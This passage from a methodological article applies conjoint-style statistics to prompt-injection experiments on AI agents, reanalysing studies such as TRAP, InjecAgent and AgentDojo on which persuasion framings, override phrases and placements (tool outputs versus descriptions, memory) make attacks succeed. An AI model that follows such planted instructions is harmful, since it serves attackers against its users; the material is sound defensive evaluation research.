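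The results for individual models are more suggestive of an interaction. Liking combined with override instructions was among the most successful pairings against both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Across all six models, liking was the second-weakest principle and override instructions were the weakest method, and their main effects predict a success rate of about 10%. Something about the pairing probably worked on those two models. But each model was tested on each pairing only 18 times, always with the same template, and the template for this pairing may just have been unusually well written.

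### Where the user sends the agent

TRAP has better evidence of an interaction between location and the user's wording. The LinkedIn experiment described earlier used two versions of the user's request. One told the agent to check the "About" section of the candidate's profile, and the other mentioned only the profile. Attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Location of the planted text | Request names "About" | Request doesn't | Difference |
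|---|---|---|---|
| Random post | 1% | 4% | −3 points |
| Candidate's post | 7% | 9% | −2 |
| "About" section | 59% | 52% | +7 |
| Recommendations | 20% | 29% | −9 |

Naming "About" raised the success rate by 7 points there and lowered it by 9 in the recommendations, an interaction of 16 points.

The exact size of the interaction is uncertain. In the paper's breakdown by model, the caption calls the entries percentages, but they look like counts. Adding them up across the three models and dividing by 140 reproduces seven of the eight rates above. The eighth, for the "About" section when the request doesn't name it, comes out at 45% instead of 52%, which would make the interaction about 22 points. The divisor of 140 is also odd, since three models with 35 texts each would give 105 runs. The signs are opposite either way.

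The paper concludes that pointing an agent to a location makes attacks stronger where the agent is already vulnerable and does little elsewhere. The experiment can't show this, because the request always pointed to "About". A request that named the recommendations might have made attacks there just as strong. A simpler explanation is that an agent sent to "About" may finish its task without reading the recommendations. Testing requests that name each section in turn, and logging what the agent reads, would distinguish between the two explanations.

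### The same text in a tool's output and its description

The study by Sakib and colleagues covers many more models and isolates location better than most. They used AgentDojo's four environments and gave the agent a tool that the attacker controls. For each pairing of a user task with an attacker goal, they appended one text to either the tool's output or its description, which the agent reads before choosing a tool. The text was identical to the byte, and the tasks and scoring were the same. They made 6,830 attempts in all. This table averages the published success rates over the four environments:

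| Model | Text in output | Text in description | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | +65.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | +29.4 |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.8% | +3.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 32.1% | 33.7% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | −4.4 |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% | −8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.4% | 30.6% | −11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 48.6% | 31.1% | −17.5 |
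| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.3% | −26.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% | −27.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% | −33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | −48.1 |
| Average | 37.5% | 31.5% | −6.0 |

The difference of differences between the top and bottom rows is 114 points. Each effect had the same direction in all four environments, so neither comes from one unusual set of tasks.

The ranking of models also changed when the text moved between tool outputs and descriptions, with 35 of the 78 possible pairs (44.9%) swapping places. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so the ranking for tool outputs barely predicted the ranking for descriptions. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 explain only part of this, since 19 of the 55 pairs among the other 11 models also swapped. Some of those swaps involve near ties. Eight models ran 175 task pairs per location and the other five ran 403, so some comparisons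 are between models tested on different sets of tasks.

Sakib and colleagues tested whether model and location interact by comparing logistic regressions with and without the interaction. The main text reports a likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much the interaction terms improve the fit, of 1036.4 on 12 degrees of freedom. The appendix reports 1351.5 on 26 for the same comparison. Twelve is correct, because 13 models and two locations add (13 − 1) × (2 − 1) interaction terms, while 26 is the number of model-location combinations. The discrepancy needs correcting, but it doesn't threaten the conclusion. The test also treats all attempts as independent, which may inflate the statistic, but even a value one-tenth as large would be far beyond chance.

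A company choosing a model could underestimate its vulnerability by testing attacks only in tool outputs. Counting the worse location in each environment, whether tool outputs or tool descriptions, raises the average attack success rate from 37.5% to 46.5%. Most of this increase comes from Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, and without them it is only 2.1 points. For the other 11 models, testing descriptions as well would usually reveal little more, but a company can't know that in advance.

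A small test may be enough to identify the riskier location for a model. Sakib and colleagues picked each model's riskier location from three environments, and the choice was right in the fourth environment 76.9% of the time. Trying both locations on five task pairs and choosing the riskier one recovered 73% of the benefit of full testing. Predicting from other model families did worse than always testing outputs.

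### When and how often the agent reads the text

Even with identical text, the two conditions differ in the model's exposure to it as well as in location. A tool's description is in the model's input from the start and normally remains there at every step, while the output appears only if the agent calls the tool. GPT-5.4's rate of 0% for outputs could therefore mean that it received the text and didn't follow it, or that it rarely called the attacker's tool. The published success rates don't distinguish between these explanations for either GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3-Flash.

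Lower exposure can't explain why GPT-4.1 complied far less often when the text was in a description than when it was in an output, because the model had the text in its input in every description run. GPT-4.1 must therefore treat the two locations differently.

The attack text may also mean something different in each place. It presents the attacker's goal as a step to complete before the tool will work properly. That makes sense in a description, which the agent reads before it calls the tool, but less sense in an output, which it reads after the call. A fairer test would use a text that fits both positions equally well, or several texts. Sakib and colleagues used one main template, and they acknowledge that they didn't cross different attack styles with location.

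One ablation removed parts of the template one at a time, using description attacks against a few susceptible models. The full template succeeded 42.2% of the time. Removing any one of the urgency, the justification, the override language or the trigger condition raised the rate to between 46.7% and 58.3%, but removing all four, which left only the bare instruction, lowered it to 21.7%. If the effects simply added up, removing all four would have raised the rate to about 82%. The parts may be partly interchangeable, so that any three are enough. However, the other rates are all consistent with 60 runs and 42.2% is not, so the full template's rate may come from a different set of cases.

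A replication with four simple scenarios outside AgentDojo found the same pattern for Gemini-3-Flash (0% attack success in outputs, 100% in descriptions) and GPT-4.1 (100% in outputs, 50% in descriptions). For Llama-3.3-70B the pattern reversed. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time in outputs and 75% in descriptions, whereas in the main study they succeeded much more often in outputs. This is weak evidence, with only four scenarios and about 20 runs per rate, but it suggests that the interaction between model and location depends on the task.

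### Defences interact with location too

Sakib and colleagues also tested three defences on three models in the banking environment:

| Defence | Success rate, output | Success rate, description | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking tool outputs as data | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering the list of tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

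Repeating the request lowered the success rate by 7.7 points for outputs and raised it by 3.5 points for descriptions. A company that tested only outputs would think it had cut its risk by two fifths, while the larger risk, from descriptions, was unchanged or slightly worse. According to the paper's introduction, the first two defences both substantially reduce attacks on outputs, but marking the outputs lowered the success rate of those attacks by only 0.7 points.

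Filtering stopped every attack in both locations by withholding tools from the agent, but it also cut the number of completed user tasks by more than half. Some of the protection may therefore come from leaving the agent unable to do much.

### What it means to call the model an attribute

A team that runs every attack on every model can measure how the effect of location differs between models, but it can't randomly assign a model's training or size. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) warns against treating such context variables as if they were independently randomised attributes. The comparison shows that Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 react differently to location, but not which of their many differences is responsible.

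Jadhav and colleagues found that combined constraints fell short of their additive predictions in both GPT-4o models but in neither GPT-4.1 model. This comparison of two families can't support their conclusion that the weakness depends on architecture rather than size, because the families also differ in training data, age and instruction tuning.

### Two markers in one attack

The InjecAgent prefix that strengthened attacks on GPT-4 but weakened them on Claude-2 combines two phrases. One stresses importance, and the other tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, separated the two phrases in a small factorial experiment. Their target was Jev, a commercial model that writes no text and instead assigns a probability to each action on a fixed list. They rebuilt 510 InjecAgent cases and ran each wording five times per case:

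| Wording | Rise in the probability of the attacker's action | Times Jev chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.28 points | 51 of 2,550 |
| Importance phrase | 3.69 | 56 of 2,550 |
| Disregard phrase | 1.08 | 0 of 2,550 |
| Both phrases | 0.86 | 0 of 2,550 |

Adding the disregard phrase to a plain request lowered the probability of the attacker's action by 3.2 points (95% interval 1.4 to 6.0). The importance phrase lowered it by 0.6 points (0.1 to 1.0).

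The interaction, calculated from the table, is (0.86 − 1.08) − (3.69 − 4.28) = +0.37 points, but its direction depends on the scale. The importance phrase reduced the attack's influence by 0.59 points (14%) without the disregard phrase and by 0.22 points (20%) with it, so the disregard phrase made the reduction smaller in points but larger in relative terms. Wu and Lim registered hypotheses only about single changes to the plain request and published no interval for the interaction, so it could easily be zero.

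Jev's actual choices are even less informative, because two of the four cells have no successes, which leaves the odds ratio for the interaction undefined. Recording probabilities let Wu and Lim measure effects that the success rate would have hidden, but most teams testing text-writing agents can't record them.

Wu and Lim's follow-up attacks, tuned by an optimiser using Jev's probabilities, point to another possible interaction. Among cases where the safe action started with a comfortable lead, tuned attacks succeeded in 4 of 29 when the attacker's text made up most of the tool output, and in 1 of 468 when it was embedded in a longer output. Wu and Lim didn't assign this feature at random and call the analysis exploratory, but the feature's effect would be easy to test by adding harmless text around the same attack.

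### Framing compared with the choice of model

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) studies attacks that persuade an agent to save the attacker's instruction in its memory or task schedule, where it can take effect in later sessions. A side experiment on a travel-booking task compared eight framings, including politeness, urgency, authority and fake form fields. Across 160 attempts with five models, the share in which the agent saved the instruction ranged from about 13% for GPT-5.4 to 94% for Qwen3-235B, a gap of 81 points. The gap between the most and least effective framings was only 15 points (70% against 55%).

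The choice of model clearly mattered a great deal, but the experiment gives no good evidence that framing matters. Each framing had 20 attempts, so 70% and 55% are 14 and 11 successes, and eight equally effective framings would typically show a larger spread than this by chance. The experiment is also too small to rule out framing effects of 10 or 20 points.

Xu and colleagues' experiment can't measure interactions between framing and model, because they tested each model on each framing only four times. They write that the spread between framings within a model was typically below 20 points. But rates based on four attempts change in steps of 25 percentage points, so the spread must be zero or at least 25. They also suggest that fake form fields work better on the two most resistant models when the attack targets the schedule. Each of those combinations had only two attempts, so they are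 right to call the finding tentative.

### Leaving interactions out of the model

Interactions are hard to estimate precisely, so analysts often test for them and drop them if they aren't significant. In a balanced experiment, this doesn't change the average effect (the AMCE), but presenting that average as the effect in one particular setting is a serious mistake.

Suppose the library team has 200 runs for each combination of style (plain or authority) and location (review or front page), with success rates around 20%. The true effect of authority is 10 points larger in reviews than on the front page. The standard error of the interaction is 5.7 points, so the test fails to detect the interaction 58% of the time. The team then drops the interaction and reports the average effect, whose standard error of 2.8 points is smaller than the 4.0 for reviews alone. But the average is 5 points below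 the true effect in reviews, so its 95% interval misses that effect about 42% of the time instead of 5%. The extra precision comes from assuming that the interaction is zero, and failing to detect an interaction doesn't justify that assumption.

The team should decide before the experiment which effect it wants to estimate. If it wants the effect in reviews, it should use only the runs in reviews and accept the wider interval.

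Including every possible interaction isn't a good solution either. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) shows that a logistic regression with all two-way interactions can easily give invalid p-values, and that adding terms can also reduce power.

### Testing whether an attribute matters at all

Ham and colleagues propose the conditional randomisation test, which needs no list of interactions. Its null hypothesis is that an attribute makes no difference to the outcome in any combination of the others. For location, the test works like this:

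1. Choose a statistic that grows if location matters, such as how much it helps a machine-learning model predict which attacks succeed.
2. Calculate the statistic from the real data.
3. Draw new locations for all runs with the original random procedure, keeping the outcomes and all other attributes as they were, and calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and count how often the redrawn data give a statistic at least as large as the real one.

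If location doesn't matter, the real assignment is one more random draw, so its statistic should be similar to those from the redraws. If only 4 of 999 redraws give a statistic at least as large, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. This p-value is valid for any sample size and any choice of statistic. A poor machine-learning model makes the test less likely to detect a real effect, but the p-value remains valid.

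The test can detect effects that cancel in an average, even when a narrow interval around zero shows that the average effect is small. In an experiment on choosing between candidates for the US Congress, the AMCE of gender had such an interval, and the original researchers concluded that voters discriminated only in presidential elections. Ham and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that gender did affect choices for Congress.

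The study of tool outputs and descriptions also has a small average effect made up of large effects in opposite directions. Its runs come in matched pairs, so a redraw would mean flipping a coin for each pair and swapping the two outcomes on heads. The sum of the squared gaps for the 13 models is a suitable statistic because squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling.

If the team redraws persuasion style separately for each run, the test will also pick up differences between individual wordings, and a single strong text could make style look important. The redraw has to relabel whole wordings, preferably by shuffling the style labels among the versions in each matched set.

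A significant result means that the attribute affects the success rate in at least one combination. It is evidence of an interaction only if the average effect is close to zero, since an attribute with the same effect everywhere would also produce a significant result. The team still has to compare success rates combination by combination to find out where the effect occurs and how large it is.

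## Testing many effects without false findings

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* covers six models, seven persuasion principles and five manipulation methods. Comparing each principle with a reference principle gives six effects, and doing the same for the methods gives four. Crossing the two attributes adds 6 × 4 = 24 interactions. A team that wants to know which features matter for each model therefore has to run 34 tests per model, or 204 in total. If no feature affected any model, about 10 of the 204 tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

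The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For 10 independent tests it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and for 34 it is 83%. Tests that share a reference level aren't independent, which changes these percentages but not the expected number of false findings.

Most conjoint studies of voters have ignored the problem. Liu and Shiraito (2023) warned about it, and Molitor and colleagues repeat the warning. Liu and Shiraito simulated 1,000 copies of the immigration experiment described earlier, which compares 41 attribute levels with their reference levels, and set every average effect to zero. More than 90% of the simulated experiments still produced at least one significant effect. Under some other settings, the figure was around 80%.

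### Four corrections applied to the same p-values

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) tested one hypothesis about each of six medical language models and published all six p-values. The table shows what the common corrections do to them. The last column and the Bonferroni column are calculations, as are most of the Holm values:

| Raw p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Chance that the effect is zero (adaptive shrinkage, assumed prior) |
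|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 5% |
| 0.011 | 0.066 | 0.055 | 0.033 | 14% |
| 0.19 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 53% |
| 0.52 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 65% |
| 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 67% |
| 0.72 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 68% |

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With six tests the threshold is 0.0083, and only the first p-value passes. Multiplying each p-value by six and comparing it with 0.05 gives the same answer. The correction keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the tests depend on one another, but it can miss many real effects.

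**Holm** sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at the second, because 0.011 is just above 0.05/5 = 0.010. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects. To get adjusted p-values, the analyst multiplies the smallest by six, the next by five, and so on, caps the results at 1, and raises any value lower than the one before it to match it. This last step can produce ties, as in an example from *evalci* where three comparisons all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Adjusted values are therefore better for deciding whether a result passes than for ranking the evidence.

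**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. It compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/6, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/6, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones. The second threshold is 0.0167, so 0.011 passes and there are two findings instead of one. However, a long list of findings will usually contain some false ones. The 5% is also an average over many experiments, so a particular list can contain a much larger share. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to depend on one another only in certain ways.

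**Adaptive shrinkage** assumes that some true effects are exactly zero and that the rest are scattered around zero. It uses all the estimated effects and their standard errors to estimate the share that are zero and the spread of the others. It then pulls every estimate towards zero, with weak estimates shrinking most proportionally. If, in the table, each standard error is 4 percentage points, half of the true effects are zero, and the others have a standard deviation of 8 points, the first effect shrinks from 12.4 points to 9.4, the second from 10.2 to 7.0, and the third from 5.2 to 2.0. In a real analysis, the software would estimate the share of zero effects and the standard deviation from the data, and six effects are far too few for that. Estimating them from 41 effects is more reasonable, though the results still depend on the assumed shape of the distribution of nonzero effects.

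### Which correction to use

Liu and Shiraito also simulated experiments in which 10 of the effects were real. Without a correction, only 248 of 1,000 experiments found exactly those 10. Almost all the corrections raised this to more than 600. Bonferroni missed at least one real effect in about 30% of experiments. Of the corrections, Benjamini–Hochberg missed the fewest real effects but produced the most false positives, and adaptive shrinkage came in between.

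They favour adaptive shrinkage when researchers have little idea which effects exist, partly because its results on real data best match the original researchers' interpretation. That match is weak evidence, since nobody knows the true effects in those data. The simulations are better evidence, and they show a trade-off in which no method is best overall.

The choice between Bonferroni and Holm rarely matters much. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which compares ways of detecting interactions in audits of language models, found that the two methods flagged almost the same combinations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared Bonferroni with Hochberg's method, which uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. On simulated yes-or-no data, the power to detect the best option was 21% with Bonferroni and 22% with Hochberg. Holm helps more when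 most of the effects are real, because each test that passes loosens the threshold for the next. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one test failed Bonferroni but passed Holm after six others had passed.

Holm suits a short list of effects that will decide something expensive, such as which defence to build. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a screening study that picks attack features for a follow-up, where one false lead in twenty does little harm.

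Correcting for multiple tests can't fix a statistic that measures the wrong thing. *LLM GerryMandering* tested a published rule that flags an interaction whenever adding a second feature moves the answers further than the first feature alone. Two features that each have their own effect can do that without interacting. The rule produced a false positive in every dataset that contained no interactions, and only about 1% of the combinations it flagged were real interactions.

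The sample size required after correcting for multiple tests grows slowly with the number of tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests multiplies the required sample by about 2.1. The same formula gives 2.1 for the 34 tests on one TRAP model and 2.6 for all 204, an increase of about a quarter.

### A reference level can hide the largest difference

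In a side experiment on GPT-4o-mini, Rashidi put four framings of the same request into the first tool output of 20 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 20 runs when the text gave the agent a new persona, in 12 when it claimed authority, in 11 when it presented the action as helpful to the user, and in 5 when it was a neutral note.

Rashidi tested the other three framings against authority, and the smallest p-value was 0.054, for the neutral note. The abstract reports a 50-point range that "does not reach statistical significance". But the 50 points are the gap between persona and neutral, and the paper didn't test that pair. Here are all six pairs, with every value except the published p-values against authority calculated from the counts:

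| Pair | Gap | Fisher's exact test | After Holm correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona and neutral | 50 points | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Authority and neutral | 35 | 0.054 | 0.27 |
| Helpful and neutral | 30 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| Persona and helpful | 20 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Persona and authority | 15 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Authority and helpful | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between persona and neutral is the largest of the six pairwise gaps, and it is still significant after correction for all six comparisons. That correction already accounts for choosing the gap because it is the largest. A chi-squared test of all four framings together, which needs no reference level, gives p = 0.014. If Rashidi had used the neutral note as the reference and corrected for three tests, the adjusted p-value for persona would have been 0.012.

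These tests aren't ideal because they treat the four groups of runs as independent, but all four used the same 20 scenarios. A paired test would count only the scenarios in which one framing succeeded and the other failed. The paper reports framing results only for five categories of four scenarios each, not for individual scenarios. Those results imply that the persona framing succeeded where the neutral one failed in 10 to 13 scenarios, and that the reverse happened in 0 to 3. The paired p-value is therefore between 0.002 and 0.021, or between 0.012 and 0.13 after correcting for the six pairwise comparisons.

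The paper's text and table are inconsistent about where the persona framing succeeded. The text describes five scenarios as resisting every framing, which would mean that persona succeeded in all the others and that the p-value is 0.002. But two of those five are deletion tasks, so persona could have succeeded in at most two of the four deletion tasks, and the table shows three. Rashidi's scenario-level results would resolve the discrepancy.

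Even if the difference is real, 50 points is probably an overestimate. Molitor and colleagues warn that significant effects in small studies can be exaggerated or have the wrong sign. Because the neutral note had 5 successes, another framing needed at least 13 to differ significantly from it, a gap of 40 points. If the true gap were 20 points, a significant result here would overstate it at least twofold. The neutral, helpful and persona framings also had only one template each, so the test compares particular texts rather than framings in general.

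### Why the best combination looks better than it is

Picking the best of many attack combinations exaggerates its success rate in the same way. In TRAP, each model was tested 18 times on each of the 35 pairings of principle and method. Suppose all 35 pairings have the same true success rate of 25% on some model. Each pairing would then be expected to succeed 4.5 times, but the highest count among the 35 would average 8.6 (48%) and the lowest about 1 (6%).

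In roughly half of such experiments, at least one pairing succeeds nine times or more. Testing that pairing by itself against 25% gives a one-sided p-value of at most 0.019, which looks convincing. A Bonferroni correction for 35 pairings raises 0.019 to 0.68. The correction stops the team from announcing a false discovery, but it doesn't change the inflated success rate of around 50%, which a reader may well remember from the paper.

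The remedy is to split the sample, as when choosing persuasion styles:

1. Split the 18 user tasks at random into two groups of nine.
2. Find the pairing with the highest success rate in the first group.
3. Report that pairing's success rate in the second group only.

The second group played no part in the choice, so if all the pairings are equal, the reported rate will average 25%. But with only nine runs, the standard error is about 14 points. Agent runs are cheap enough that a fresh experiment is usually better. The team can run each of the three leading pairings 200 more times, which lowers the standard error to about 3 points if the runs are independent.

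New runs should also use new wordings. TRAP used only one template for each pairing, so splitting its data would guard against chance variation between runs but not against effects specific to a template's wording.

### Choosing the family and registering it

Every correction except adaptive shrinkage uses the number of tests directly, so the team has to decide which tests belong in the same group, called a family. In a study the size of TRAP, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for the ten main effects on one model, 0.0015 if the family includes that model's interactions, and 0.00025 if it also covers all six models. An effect with p = 0.001 is significant at the first two thresholds but not the third.

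The family of tests should match the claim the team wants to make. A company that uses GPT-5 and wants to know which persuasion principles affect it needs to correct only for the tests on GPT-5. Researchers who test six models and report a weakness in whichever model shows one should correct for the tests on all six. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows the first approach. It compares each of two systems with language-model judges 27 times and treats each set of 27 comparisons as a family, so adding the second system didn't change the corrected results for the first.

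A ranking involves more tests than it appears to. *Evalci* ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours, but corrects for all 36 pairs. A paper that ranks TRAP's seven principles makes 21 comparisons, even though a regression reports only six coefficients. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* allows researchers to correct for neighbouring pairs only or for all pairs, if they declare which before seeing any p-values.

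Preregistration lets others check that declaration, because the team files a dated plan with a public registry before the main runs. For an agent experiment, the plan should list the main outcome, the reference levels, the weights used in the averages, the families of tests and their corrections, the rules for excluding runs, and the sample size. The team can still publish anything else it notices, but it should label those results exploratory and correct for the number of comparisons it examined.

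Registration offers weaker protection against false findings in agent studies than in surveys. A survey of thousands of people is too expensive to run in secret first, but Rashidi's 460 runs cost 36 US cents and took about 25 minutes. A team could try a dozen versions of such an experiment and register the one that worked, and a registration date can't rule this out. The team can make its plan more convincing by committing to test on wordings and user tasks that somebody else writes after the filing date, or on a model that isn't yet available.

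### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result may not be evidence of no effect, though it is often reported that way. Rashidi found that attacks at the first tool call succeeded in 12, 12 and 13 of 20 runs when the agent was limited to three, five and seven turns, and concluded that the turn limit is not a risk factor. If the runs are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the change in success rate from three turns to seven is −20 to +30 percentage points. Pairing the runs by scenario might narrow the interval a lot, but the three success rates alone don't establish Rashidi's conclusion.

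An equivalence test is used to check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The team chooses a margin, such as 5 points in either direction, and runs two one-sided tests, one against an effect of −5 points or lower and one against an effect of +5 points or higher. If both are significant at the 5% level, the team can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

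Guerra and colleagues did this in their study of fabricated web pages and AI search tools. Three factors had no significant effect on whether an attack succeeded: which search tool the user chose, the tone of the user's question, and whether the page had features meant to attract AI search tools, such as a summary and statistics. The researchers then tested whether each level's odds of success were within a factor of 2, and within a factor of 1.5, of the average for that factor:

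| Factor | Test for any effect | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page features | p = 0.455 | yes (p < 0.001) | yes |
| Search tool | p = 0.350 | yes (p = 0.005) | only Sonar Pro |
| Tone of the question | p = 0.072 | yes (p = 0.004) | only the neutral tone |

This is much more informative than three non-significant results, and Guerra and colleagues say that smaller effects remain possible. But a margin of a factor of 2 in the odds is wide. Starting from the study's overall success rate of 31%, it covers rates from 18% to 47%.

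Their summary also goes slightly beyond what the tests show. It rules out large effects such as halving the odds, but the tests compare each level with the average of all levels, not with another level. Two tones could each be within a factor of 2 of the average and still differ from each other by up to a factor of 4. The estimated odds were 41% lower for a sceptical question than for an excited one, and these tests don't exclude a true reduction of more than half.

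The result for page features seems less certain than reported for another reason. Only 10 of the 56 pages lacked the features, and success rates varied greatly between pages. The study's estimate of that variation implies a standard error of at least 0.24 for the coefficient, in log odds, while the published interval implies 0.13. Guerra and colleagues used a fast approximation to calculate uncertainty, and they warn that estimates can depend on this choice. With a standard error of 0.24, the features would still pass the test with a factor of 2 but fail the test with a factor of 1.5.

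Researchers who want to show equivalence need to plan for it, because a small study can't demonstrate it. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is zero, they need a margin of about 2.9 standard errors. In the library study, with 600 runs per persuasion style, that margin is about 7 points if every run has its own wording and about 18 points if each style has only five wordings. A team using five wordings per style could therefore fail to find an effect of authority and also fail to show that the effect is smaller than 15 points.

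### Looking at the results before the experiment ends

Agent runs arrive one after another, so an experimenter can check the p-value along the way and stop as soon as it drops below 0.05. This makes false positives more likely, because each check is another chance to get one. Molitor and colleagues simulated a conjoint experiment in which no attribute had any effect and calculated an ordinary p-value after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. In about 35% of the simulations, the p-value fell to 0.05 or lower at least once.

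Their method replaces the ordinary test with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. If the attribute has no effect, the measure's expected value is at most 1 no matter how the team decides when to stop, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A team can therefore check after every run and declare an effect the first time the measure reaches 20, with a false positive rate of at most about 5%. One divided by the measure serves as a p-value.

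For a single effect in a large sample, their formula simplifies to approximately

E = √(λ / (λ + G)) × exp[(t² / 2) × G / (λ + G)]

where G is the number of independent clusters so far, t is the estimated effect divided by its clustered standard error, and λ is a constant that the team sets before the first run. λ determines the sample size at which the method is most sensitive. Even at that size, t has to reach about 3.0 for E to reach 20, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary test, so the intervals are about one and a half times as wide.

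Being able to stop at any time makes effects harder to detect with the same amount of data. Molitor and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which 18,021 Europeans judged asylum seekers. With all the data, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and the new intervals did so for 20. However, researchers using the new intervals could have detected the effect of an applicant's reason for migrating after about 400 respondents, and the effect of coming from Syria after about 5,800.

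A team can stop the experiment when an effect becomes significant, when its interval is narrow enough, or when both are true. Requiring both is usually the best rule for attack features, because a defender needs to know the size of an effect, and an effect that has only just become significant is likely to be overestimated. For effects that may be zero, only the interval-width rule will reliably end the experiment.

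The method needs new independent clusters throughout the experiment. In a survey, each new respondent is a cluster. For persuasion style in an agent experiment, the cluster is the wording, so the team needs to keep adding new matched sets of texts. The approximation is also unsuitable for a handful of clusters, and in the simulations the first check came only after 100 respondents.

A method that protects against repeated looks at the data still needs a correction when a team tests many effects. A team that monitors ten effects can apply Bonferroni by waiting for E to reach 200 instead of 20. Benjamini–Hochberg also has a version for e-values, which controls the false discovery rate however the tests depend on one another. The ordinary version is guaranteed to do so only under further assumptions, so the e-value version is useful when many effects share a reference level, which makes their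 tests dependent.

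## Applying the results to real attackers and newer agents

Suppose authority adds 20 points to an attack's success rate in tool descriptions and nothing in the text of web pages. If a team plants half of its test attacks in each location, the average effect of authority is 10 points. If 90% of real attacks use page text and the rest use tool descriptions, the average effect on real attacks is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. Both numbers are correct AMCEs, but the 2-point effect applies to the attacks a company faces today. It will no longer apply if attackers move to tool descriptions or the company switches to a model that reacts differently.

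### Weighting attacks by how often they occur

The 2 points are a population AMCE, which de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) define in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* as the average effect over the profiles in a target population. They reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% of the articles drew the levels of every attribute with equal probability. In fewer than 4% of the studies, the main text gave a theoretical reason for the choice of probabilities.

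Equal probabilities cause a large error only when the attribute interacts with another and the real mixture is far from even. In the example, the interaction is 20 points and the share of attacks in tool descriptions falls from 50% to 10%, so the average changes by 20 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −8 points.

In the experiment on candidates for the US Congress, gender had almost no average effect when the values of each characteristic were equally likely. Those probabilities gave two thirds of the Republican candidates a neutral or pro-choice position on abortion, but only 3 of 296 real Republican legislators held one. When de la Cuesta and colleagues instead averaged over the characteristics of actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

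A team that knows the real mixture in advance can build it into the experiment in three ways:

| Design | How the software draws attacks | What the team must know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Whole profiles, as often as they really occur | The frequency of every combination | Such data rarely exist |
| Marginal | Each attribute separately, at its real frequencies | The frequency of each level | Biased if three or more attributes interact |
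| Mixed | The attribute under study evenly, the others at their real frequencies | The joint frequencies of the other attributes | Suits only one or two attributes of interest |

The marginal design draws an attack's location and its fit with the user's task separately. Suppose authority works only in tool descriptions that match the task, and real attackers who use tool descriptions nearly always match it. The design then produces too few tool descriptions that match the task, so the experiment understates the effect of authority.

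The team can also draw everything evenly and reweight afterwards, as described earlier. With 600 runs in each location and a target of 90% page text, the weights are 1.8 for page runs and 0.2 for description runs. The effective sample size is

(Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²) = 1,200² / 1,968 = 732

so the 1,200 runs estimate the population AMCE about as precisely as 732 runs drawn at the real frequencies. In return, the team has 600 runs in tool descriptions instead of 120. At a success rate of 20%, and ignoring clustering, the standard error of authority's effect there is 3.3 points instead of 7.3. For most agent studies that is a good trade, because the real mixture is uncertain and the team may want to change the weights later.

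With many attributes, some combinations will have too few runs to reweight directly. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest fitting a regression with all two-way interactions and averaging its coefficients, weighted by each level's real frequency. This requires no data on how often combinations occur in reality, but it assumes no three-way interactions, and its standard errors can be large. The regression also shows which attribute is responsible when the population AMCE differs from the equally weighted one.

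Even the population AMCE has the wrong weights for some decisions. Suppose tool descriptions carry 10% of all attacks but half of those that invoke authority. Removing the appeal to authority from the attacks that use it would then lower their success rate by 10 points on average, not 2. A company considering a defence against false authority needs the 10-point estimate.

### What is known about real attacks

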